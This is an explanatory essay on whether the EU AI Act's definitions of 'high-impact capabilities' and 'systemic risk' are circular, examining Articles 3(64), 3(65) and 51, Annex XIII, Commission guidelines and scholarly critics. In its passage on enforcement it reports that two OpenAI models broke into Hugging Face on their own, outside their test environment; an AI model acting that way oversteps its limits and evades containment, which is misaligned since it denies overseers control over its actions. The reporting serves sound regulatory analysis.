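# High-impact capabilities and systemic risk in the EU AI Act: are the definitions circular?

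## What the EU AI Act regulates and why the definitions matter

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own software. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to a subset of these models, those "with systemic risk".

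Who belongs to that group depends on a few linked definitions, which lawyers have doubted from the start. Five weeks after negotiators agreed on the Act, Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, called the definitions in a leaked draft "tautologically structured" and predicted that they would be hard to interpret consistently. The final Act kept that structure. It defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", and defines those in terms of what the most advanced models can do. If the definitions are circular, nobody can apply them without already knowing which models they cover.

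The Act avoids this difficulty for AI systems because it regulates them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan, which carry heavy requirements. Lighter transparency rules apply to systems such as chatbots, which must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Everything else is mostly unregulated.

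This kind of scheme does not work for a general-purpose model, since the same model may draft wedding speeches for one customer and screen job applicants for another. The legislature therefore sorted models on a different basis. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. Yet the name of the upper tier of models refers to risk, even though the test for entering it is mostly about capability.

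### The two tiers of models

Both tiers bind the provider, the company or body that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the market. The basic duties are in Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text (the Act with later amendments merged in). Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are mostly paperwork. A provider must record how it tested the model, but Article 53 does not require it to reduce a danger that the tests reveal.

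Article 55 adds that obligation for models with systemic risk. Their providers must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these come from developing the model, marketing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
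- keep the model, and the physical infrastructure it sits on, adequately secure against cyberattack.

These phrases are broad. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out how providers can show compliance, makes them more like instructions. One of its commitments covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains each measure in that commitment. The provider has to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), describe the allocation in its written safety framework, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. A company just below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to do any of this.

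The difference is greatest for a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) public. If the model is not classified as having systemic risk, the provider does not have to document it or inform downstream companies, though it must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. A systemic-risk classification removes this exemption and adds the four extra duties. The provider must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Some of the extra duties are hard to reconcile with open release because a provider cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded.

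The maximum fine, however, is the same in both tiers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider in the higher tier has more obligations it can be fined for breaching, and the additional ones cost more to meet.

The public, by contrast, could be harmed if a dangerous model is not classified as posing systemic risk. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models would then not require anyone to look for the danger before people start using the model.

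"Systemic risk" appears in the name of the tier and also in Article 55, where it determines what the provider has to test for, assess and mitigate. A definition that is too narrow may therefore leave out models that ought to be in the tier, and even when a model is in the tier, the provider may have no duty to examine a serious risk that falls outside the definition.

### How systemic risk entered the bill

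The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained none of this. Its drafters had in mind narrow models, such as those that classify images or text, and asked model developers only to cooperate with the companies selling finished systems. According to Kutterer, governments and parliamentarians then caught up with the technology at different speeds.

The Council, which represents the member states, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI under its Slovenian presidency in 2021, then gave it its own title in the draft under the French presidency in 2022. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position covered only high-risk uses, left the details for the Commission to fill in later, and exempted model providers that prohibited high-risk uses in their terms of service.

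Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its June 2023 position put duties on the providers of all foundation models (the term then used for general-purpose models). Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable harm from their models to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democratic institutions and the rule of law, and to involve independent experts in doing so. The position had no special tier for the most capable models.

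Parliament, the Council and the Commission added the systemic-risk tier in the final negotiations, which ended in a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Kutterer traces its structure to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which imposes basic duties on all platforms and heavier ones, aimed at "systemic risks", on very large platforms. A provider's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Training compute was also proposed as a marker late in the process, and negotiators considered figures across five orders of magnitude before settling on 10^25 operations. Kutterer suspects that time pressure and that year's heated debate over whether AI threatens human existence influenced the result. This seems plausible, though it is a guess about motives.

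The AI Act borrowed its two tiers and the phrase "systemic risk" from the Digital Services Act, but changed the test for entering the upper tier. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform enters that tier when it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, which anyone with access to the figures can check without looking at other platforms. The AI Act's test instead depends on how a model compares with other models.

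The phrase "systemic risk" also had no settled meaning. It comes from finance, where it describes a failure that spreads through the whole system, and Kutterer found no common method for defining it in the technology sector. The first very large platforms had to submit their first systemic-risk assessments by the end of August 2023, little more than three months before the deal on the AI Act, so negotiators had almost no experience to draw on.

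### Which texts bind, and who can change them

Arguments about the definitions draw on several kinds of document, and these differ a good deal in legal weight.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article | Parliament and Council | Binding | Article 51, on which models have systemic risk |
| Annex | Parliament and Council | Binding | Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model |
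| Recital | Parliament and Council | Explanatory | Recital 111, on classifying models |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding | A change to the compute threshold |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding | Guidelines of 18 July 2025 on who is covered |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts; the Commission assesses it | Voluntary | Code of July 2025 |

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that come before the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they create no duties by themselves, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. A recital can therefore help settle what a vague article means, but it cannot replace a clear one.

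Delegated acts let the Commission update parts of the law without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it amend the thresholds for classifying models and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52(4) lets it amend the criteria in Annex XIII. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, which either can extend by another three, and either can revoke the power. The Commission cannot use this power to change the definitions, which are in Article 3. If they are circular, the Commission can work around the problem by improving the thresholds and criteria, but only Parliament and the Council can fix the definitions.

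The Commission has also been slow to update the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure.

Following the Code of Practice helps a provider show compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, under which the law treats the provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Only harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, provide this presumption. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, so no provider can have this presumption.

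Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks that yields a score, so that people can compare models. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but a benchmark measures the resulting model's performance and so requires a model to test. Under the Act, capability is the legal test, and compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) blurs this distinction by describing the upper tier as models with "very advanced computing capabilities", a phrase that mixes what a model can do with how much computing its developer used to train it.

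### When the duties apply, and what changed in 2026

The duties of both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures, restrict their market access and impose fines. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

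The delay between providers' duties taking effect and their enforcement drew complaints shortly before it ended. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. After enforcement began, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

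Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, adds prohibitions on sexual imagery, and widens the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems. Readers with an older copy of the Act might reasonably wonder whether the amendment also fixed the definitions.

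The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) makes 43 numbered changes to the Act but leaves the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, in Articles 3(64) and 3(65), unchanged. In Article 3, it amends only the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size. In the chapter on models, it amends only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Articles 51 and 52, on classification and its procedure, the duties in Article 55, and the criteria in Annex XIII are also unchanged. The marked-up copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also shows no change to either definition. The definitions that the Commission can now enforce with fines differ in some of their wording from the leaked draft that Kutterer criticised in January 2024, but they still refer to one another in the way she called tautological.

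## How the definitions refer to one another

Kutterer called the draft definitions tautological, implying that following them leads back to the start. The relevant passages in the final text are short, so readers can check whether the criticism applies to them.

Article 3(64), as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the companies that build on a model and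 their customers).

Article 51 uses these terms to sort models into tiers. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a) if an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, shows that it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)".

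Annex XIII lists seven criteria for such a designation. Point (d), as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, requires the Commission to consider a model's modalities (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images), including the "thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities" for each modality. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the "associated systemic risk".

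| Passage | What it defines or tests | What a reader must already know to apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 3(64) | High-impact capabilities | Which models are the most advanced |
| Article 3(65) | Systemic risk | Which capabilities are high-impact |
| Article 51(1)(a) | Entry to the upper tier by capability | Which capabilities are high-impact |
| Article 51(1)(b) | Entry to the upper tier by designation | What is equivalent to the capabilities in point (a) |
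| Article 51(2) | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | The model's training compute |
| Annex XIII(d) | Equivalence to high-impact capabilities | The thresholds for high-impact capabilities |
| Recital 111 | Whether a threshold or benchmark is suitable | Which models carry systemic risk |

### Circles, missing starting points and vagueness

Critics of the Act use "tautological", "recursive" and "ambiguous" almost interchangeably, but the words describe different faults, with different cures.

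In a strict circle, two terms define each other. A dictionary might explain "valuable" as "having worth" and "worth" as "the quality of being valuable". Someone who knows neither word can't learn what either means from these definitions. To fix this, the dictionary must define one of the words without relying on the other.

A definition can also refer to itself and still work. Suppose a tennis club's rules define a member as anyone whom two existing members have admitted. The rule works if the club also has a list of founders. To find out whether Maria is a member, the secretary looks up who admitted her, then who admitted them, and so on back to the founders. Mathematicians call this a recursive definition with a base case. Without the founders' list, the secretary could go back through the records forever, and the rule would be equally consistent with the club having no members at all.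 Adding a starting point, which can be a list of names or a number, fixes the problem.

Vagueness is a more ordinary problem than circularity. A rule that a park closes "in heavy rain" is vague, but it doesn't refer to itself or to any other rule. Everyone agrees that a thunderstorm counts and a light drizzle doesn't, but people disagree about the rain in between, so someone with authority has to decide what counts as heavy.

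### From systemic risk to "most advanced"

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines by reference to the most advanced models. The references end there, because the Act does not define "most advanced". The two definitions are not strictly circular, since Article 3(64) does not mention risk.

Substituting one definition into the other shows that they are not strictly circular. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as risks specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which replaces the term "high-impact capabilities" with the content of its definition in Article 3(64). The resulting phrase is readable, and a person who can rank models can apply it, whereas substitution in a strict circle would only bring back the original term.

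Chains of definitions like this are common in Article 3. A provider is someone who, among other things, places a model on the market. "Placing on the market" means first making it available on the market, and "making available" means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. These three definitions end in ordinary words that courts can apply. The chain involving high-impact capabilities is shorter, but it ends in a phrase that is much harder to apply.

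Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) relies on the definition of high-impact capabilities but not on the definition of systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find it confusing that the Act defines systemic risk "quite separately from Article 51". They argue that a model should have to meet both definitions before it enters the systemic-risk tier. Even if they are right, the references still run in one direction, because the tier refers to systemic risk, the definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities, and the definition of those capabilities refers to the most advanced models.

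The last step in the chain, though, is circular as well as vague. The Commission's guidelines treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". This reading is natural, since a model that matches the most advanced models is presumably one of them. But it means that a reader must already know which models are the most advanced to work out whether a given model is among them.

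Suppose five models score 90, 85, 80, 60 and 40 on an agreed test. If the most advanced models are the top three, a model needs 80 points to match the weakest of them, and exactly three models have that. If the most advanced models are the top four, the threshold drops to 60, which exactly four models reach. In general, a group fits the definition if it contains exactly the models that score at least as high as its lowest member, which is true of every group taken from the top of the list. The definition rules out selections such as first and fourth place without second and third, but it allows both the top three and the top four. Requiring a model to match the best one would give a unique answer, but the Act refers to "models" in the plural, and the Commission's "amongst" also suggests a group.

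Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it doesn't identify those models. Article 51(2) partly fills this gap. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and a provider can check its compute against this threshold without knowing anything about rival models.

The threshold only partly replaces the comparison with the most advanced models, for two reasons. First, a provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, the Commission then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, which is the comparison the threshold had avoided. Second, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", which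 is hard to separate from what the most advanced models can do. These amendments are workable as long as each one produces a definite figure.

### Where a loop can close

The sentence on "strong predictors" in Recital 111 is the most likely source of real circularity, because it links the measurement of capability to systemic risk.

Suppose the AI Office wants to adopt a benchmark of hard biology problems. To satisfy the recital, it has to show that high scores predict systemic risk, so it gathers models with high and low scores and looks for systemic risks in each. It finds that one model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Under Article 3(65), this danger is a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Office must therefore know which capabilities are high-impact, but it wanted the benchmark in order to find that out.

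Another part of the recital begins its account of classification with the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". Accepting this premise would be a poor way for the Office to show that a measure predicts systemic risk, because any accurate measure of capability would then do so, and the demand for strong predictors would exclude only bad measures of capability. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act leaves the causal link between capability and systemic risk "assumed rather than demonstrated".

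The Office has two better ways to avoid the circularity. It could judge the benchmark against harm it can observe directly, for instance by measuring how much a model improves amateurs' success at a laboratory task. Recital 110 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 110*) would support this approach, since its examples of systemic risks include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, which people can recognise without ranking models. The Office could also identify the most advanced models by other means, such as training compute or expert judgement, and then check whether the benchmark picks out the same ones.

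The recital is also not binding, and Article 51(1)(a), which is, requires only "appropriate" tools and methodologies. The risk of circularity therefore arises when the Office chooses a benchmark. The Office can avoid it, but the text does little to prevent it.

Risk can also affect the capability test when officials set the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) also let risk influence the threshold in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They combine a model's benchmark scores into one number and compare it with the score of a named reference model, which marks the cut-off. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration but leave the choice of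 reference model to the enforcement authority, which should base it on "legal, policy, and risk considerations".

Whether this is circular depends on what "risk" means. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an authority can estimate that without using the term "high-impact capabilities". If it picks a reference model on that basis, it avoids any circle and supplies the missing starting point, a named model with which others can be compared. But if the authority asks which models pose *systemic* risk and sets the bar for high-impact capabilities accordingly, each term defines the other. That would be the strict circle that Kutterer's word suggests. It would come from how the authority applied the Act, because Article 3(64) does not call for it.

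Under Annex XIII(d), the Commission must consider the thresholds for high-impact capabilities when deciding whether a model's capabilities are equivalent to them. This is not circular if the thresholds are set elsewhere in the law, because a judgement of equivalence needs something to compare with. However, the annex refers to thresholds "for each modality", while Article 51 contains a single compute figure for all models, whether they produce text, images or sound. The guidelines of July 2025 left further tools and methodologies to future delegated acts. Until the Commission sets thresholds by modality, this part of point (d) refers to something that the Act does not contain. The Commission can still designate models, because the other criteria include simple quantities such as the number of parameters (the learned values in a model) and the number of registered users.

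Article 51(1)(b) has a similar gap. It covers models with "an impact equivalent" to what point (a) sets out, but point (a) sets out only capabilities. Annex XIII(f) fills the gap by presuming that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Recital 111 likewise treats reach as a separate reason for putting a model in the upper tier. This route isn't circular because it doesn't depend on ranking models. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy. The study proposes that wide use alone can make even a non-advanced model a potential source of harm to society.

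That proposal is plausible, but it fits badly with Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, a provider can persuade the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and therefore presents no systemic risks. The Commission may still designate the same model later under Annex XIII, where reach is one of the criteria. The provider would then have to assess and mitigate systemic risks that, on a strict reading of Article 3(65), the model cannot have. Fixing the circularity would not remove this contradiction between two parts of the Act.

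### What the critics object to

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes the most direct complaint about the capability definition. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), he writes that "this definition is recursive" and explains that high-impact capabilities are those "higher than what they are now". His explanation is stricter than the Act, which says "match or exceed". If a model had to exceed the present level, no existing model could qualify, but under the Act's wording the best model today qualifies by matching itself. Carey is right, though, that the definition measures models against a level that other models set, and that this level rises as they improve.

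He also finds it paradoxical that regulators can identify high-impact capabilities only after a model is on the market or in the hands of developers. Recital 111 says only that people may understand the *full range* of a model's capabilities better at that stage. The Commission's guidelines let providers submit forecast benchmark results when they notify a model, which may happen before training ends. So an early judgement is possible, though it may be wrong.

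Carey's concern about foreseeability is harder to answer. Regulators derive the thresholds from past models and will revise them in light of later ones, so a company planning a long training run cannot be sure which threshold will apply when it finishes. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote of empty formulas that leave the real decision open while giving the impression that something is happening. A starting point would not fully solve this, because companies could use it to tell which models qualify today but not which will qualify next year.

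Other critics mostly object to vagueness. Theodoros Karathanasis, as summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds Article 3(65) ambiguous because it uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact", which leaves unclear where the risk comes from and how large its effect on the market must be. Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity, for example by arguing that a serious risk is not a "systemic" one. Khutsishvili argues more broadly that terms such as "systemic risk" look fixed on the page but "remain unsettled, contested, and context-dependent" in practice. Her worry partly conflicts with Carey's, since she fears that the law has frozen its categories too early, whereas he thinks that it has left them too open. Both could be right, because the Act fixes the terms but leaves much of their content to later decisions.

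### Can practice settle the definitions?

A lawyer defending the Act could reply that legal definitions often depend on one another, and that nobody expects the text alone to settle every case. Regulators issue guidance, companies adapt to it, and courts decide the remaining disputes. According to the European Commission's recent report on the Code of Practice, interpreters of such a text usually consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rule. They also consider *effet utile*, the principle that a court should prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

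These methods help with Article 3(64). The word "recorded" suggests measured results, so a developer's claims about its model would not be enough. Article 51 shows what kinds of measurement the legislature had in mind, namely benchmarks and training compute. *Effet utile* counts against any reading that makes the definition circular, so that it covers no model. A court that could choose between ordinary risk and systemic risk as the basis for setting the threshold would have good reason to choose the one that lets the definition apply.

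The Commission has already used a compute threshold to clarify another vague definition. Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality", and the Commission concedes in its guidelines that this wording gives providers no specific criteria to check. It therefore added an indicative test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The legal definition still applies in unusual cases. A model that passes the test but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model that fails it may still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

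The European Commission did not add a comparable test for high-impact capabilities. It kept the compute presumption and declined to tie the term to any fixed level of capability. Its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so there has been little time for practice to settle how the Act should be interpreted.

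Leaving the definitions to be settled in practice also gives the Commission considerable power in the meantime. Hacker and colleagues cite Palumbo's constitutional concern about how much political discretion the vague systemic-risk framework delegates, and to whom. The guidelines add to that power. If a provider believes that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its training compute, it must supply the evidence and meet the upper-tier duties while the Commission considers the case.

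## Which models count as the most advanced

A provider that contests its classification has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, so it needs to know how the Commission will decide which models belong to that group. Article 3(64) compares a model with "the most advanced" ones but does not specify how many models that includes, which abilities count, who records them or on what date. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the Commission keeps broad leeway over a standard that was deliberately left vague because it is expected to evolve.

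### Matching a group

A model could match a group by equalling its best member, its average or its weakest member. Suppose five models score 90, 84, 70, 55 and 40 on an accepted test, and the regulator has declared the first three the most advanced. Their average is about 81. If a model must reach the average, the model with 70 is among the most advanced but lacks high-impact capabilities. If it must reach the best score, the model with 84 also lacks them. All three have them only if the threshold is the weakest member's score. The Commission treats having high-impact capabilities and being among the most advanced models as the same thing, so it has to use the weakest member as the threshold, unless it wants a group containing only the leader.

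A model qualifies if its score is at least the lowest score in the group of most advanced models, A. If A is just the set of models that qualify, every cut-off satisfies the definition, as in the earlier example of five models, so the definition doesn't determine which models qualify.

To prove this, let c be any cut-off that at least one model reaches, and let A be the set of all models that score at least c. Let L be the lowest score in A, which is at least c. Every model in A scores at least L, so it qualifies. Any model that qualifies scores at least L, and therefore at least c, so it is in A. So the qualifying models are exactly those in A, whatever the value of c.

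| Cut-off c | Models in A | Lowest score in A | Models that qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 75 | 90, 84 | 84 | 90, 84 |
| 60 | 90, 84, 70 | 70 | 90, 84, 70 |
| 50 | 90, 84, 70, 55 | 55 | 90, 84, 70, 55 |
| 10 | 90, 84, 70, 55, 40 | 40 | 90, 84, 70, 55, 40 |

An official who counts only the leading model and one who counts all five can both rely on Article 3(64) without misapplying it.

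The Joint Research Centre's study of high-impact capabilities has the same problem. There, Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the updated threshold should separate the least capable of the models "considered to be 'most advanced'" from the most capable model outside that group. This is enough to place the threshold correctly once somebody has chosen the group, but it doesn't explain how to choose it.

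### Facts that would fix the group

A regulator can settle A by adding a fact that the definition lacks. If it counts the top three models as the most advanced, the line is 70. If it instead includes every model within ten points of the leader, the line is 80 and only the top two qualify. It could also name a model as the threshold. If it names the one that scores 55, four models qualify.

A date also helps, but it isn't enough alone, because the definition must still say which of the models available that day sets the threshold. "The best model on 1 August 2024" would specify the date and the model. If that model scored 70 points, the threshold would be 70.

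All of these cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. Taking a fixed number of models, such as the top three, ignores the gaps between them, so the third could trail the leader by 20 points and still count. Setting a maximum distance from the leader accounts for gaps but depends on the test's scale, since ten points near the top may represent far more progress than ten points in the middle.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a distance rule that avoids the problem of test scales by using training compute. At the start of a three-month period, the regulator records the compute used in the largest training run so far. During that period, extra requirements apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that amount. The rule refers to other models, but it isn't circular, because the regulator records the comparison figure before the new models arrive.

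The legislature had a similar phrase available that specified a time. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the EU endorsed five weeks before the political deal on the AI Act, locates the risks of frontier AI in models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today's" sets the time of the comparison, though it doesn't settle how many models count as the most advanced. Article 3(64) uses almost the same wording, but with "recorded" in place of "present in today's".

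The European Commission's guidelines partly explain how to make this comparison. The Commission compares models as of the date of notification, and it considers benchmark scores and how far the model's training compute exceeds the legal threshold. But it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, how close to them a model must be, or name any of them, so providers can't use the guidelines to work out which models qualify.

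The Commission could add such a fact in a delegated act, but it has had other priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

### More than one ability

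So far each model has had a single score, but real models have many abilities, and with two or more there may be no single ranking. Suppose model X scores 90 in coding and 40 in biology, while model Y scores 60 and 80. Which model leads overall depends on the weights chosen for the two abilities. With equal weights Y leads by 70 to 65, but if coding counts double, X leads by 73 to 67.

"Match or exceed" also becomes ambiguous. Suppose the most advanced models are X, which scores 90 in coding and 40 in biology, and Y, which scores 60 in coding and 80 in biology. A third model, Z, scores 62 in coding and 42 in biology. If Z has to reach the group's lowest score on each test, it qualifies, even though it is far below X in coding and Y in biology. If it has to reach the highest score on each test, it doesn't qualify, but neither do X and Y. If matching the best score on one test is enough, a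 model that equals X in coding qualifies even if it has no ability in biology. Article 3(64) uses the plural "capabilities" but doesn't specify which of these readings applies.

Annex XIII doesn't settle which models count as the most advanced either. As Carey points out, it is unclear whether the Commission must apply all of the annex's criteria or may choose among them, and the annex gives them no weights.

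The problem is probably smaller for language models than the example suggests, because their abilities tend to rise together. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite earlier statistical studies in which one to three underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models' scores. This gives some support to a single ranking of general capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues also warn that the results depend on which models and tests are analysed, and that coding tests would be no use for assessing ability in biology.

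A general ranking can miss a model that is advanced in one field. ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale, has a good claim to be among the most advanced models anywhere in that field. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* whether the Act's strictest duties apply to it. They judge that it could make several steps in building a biological weapon easier, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the real-world danger.

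But Article 3(64) compares only general-purpose models, and ESM3 probably isn't one, since it generates proteins and the Commission's indicative test is whether a model can generate language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act itself is less clear, because it does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field amounts to "significant generality". They still conclude that ESM3 currently seems to escape meaningful regulation under the Act. On that view, a better protein model would not enter the upper tier or raise the standard other models must meet to enter it.

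This result seems inconsistent with Annex XIII of the Act, which lists biological sequences as an example of a modality that the Commission should consider. The Bletchley Declaration does not have this gap because it covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities as well as general-purpose models.

### Who records the capabilities, and when

The Act doesn't specify who should record models' capabilities. In practice, developers publish most of the scores, and their testing methods vary. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, come from elaborate set-ups, such as giving the model many worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. A developer that gave its model one attempt and no examples could get a lower score even if its model were no weaker.

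The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company's unreleased model therefore doesn't raise the standard for high-impact capabilities, even if it is stronger than any model on the market. It is less clear whether a model marketed only outside the EU counts. Its provider has no duties under this part of the Act, but Article 3(64) doesn't limit the comparison to models available in the EU.

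The timing of the record matters even more. Suppose developers release two new models that score 97 and 95, and the original five do not change.

| Rule | Who qualifies before | Who qualifies after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current top three | 90, 84, 70 (line at 70) | 97, 95, 90 (line at 90) |
| Within ten points of the current leader | 90, 84 (line at 80) | 97, 95, 90 (line at 87) |
| A line frozen at the old third place | 90, 84, 70 (line at 70) | 97, 95, 90, 84, 70 (line at 70) |

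Under the first rule, the line rises from 70 to 90, and the models with 84 and 70 points drop out although they have not changed. If the line is frozen, no model drops out, and the tier can only grow as developers release better models, so in time it would include quite ordinary ones.

A lawyer would struggle to sustain the argument that "recorded", as a past participle, refers to records that already existed when the Act was adopted. The Commission rejects a fixed level of capability in its guidelines, and Article 51(3) requires it to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art.

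On an intermediate reading, the Commission compares each model with its rivals only once, when the provider notifies the Commission about it, and the result stands. The models with 84 and 70 points would stay in the tier because they were near the top when they were released. A new model with 84 points would not enter the tier, because it would be released after the models with 97 and 95 points. Providers of two equally capable models would then have different duties because of the models' release dates.

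The guidelines don't fully settle which reading applies to a model that rivals have overtaken. If the Commission designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, citing new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the release of better models would presumably count. For a model classified because of its training compute, the guidelines describe only the arguments that a provider submits with its notification. Hobbhahn and colleagues assume that overtaken models leave the systemic-risk tier when the threshold rises.

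### Moving targets, plateaus and old records

Hacker and colleagues object to this effect, which they call the "moving target problem", because new releases push older models out of the tier "despite unchanged risks and deployment contexts". If the model with 84 points could help a criminal write malicious software before the better models came out, it can still do so afterwards. Hacker and colleagues find the Digital Services Act sounder on this point. A platform with 45 million users in the EU stays in that law's upper tier however large its competitors grow.

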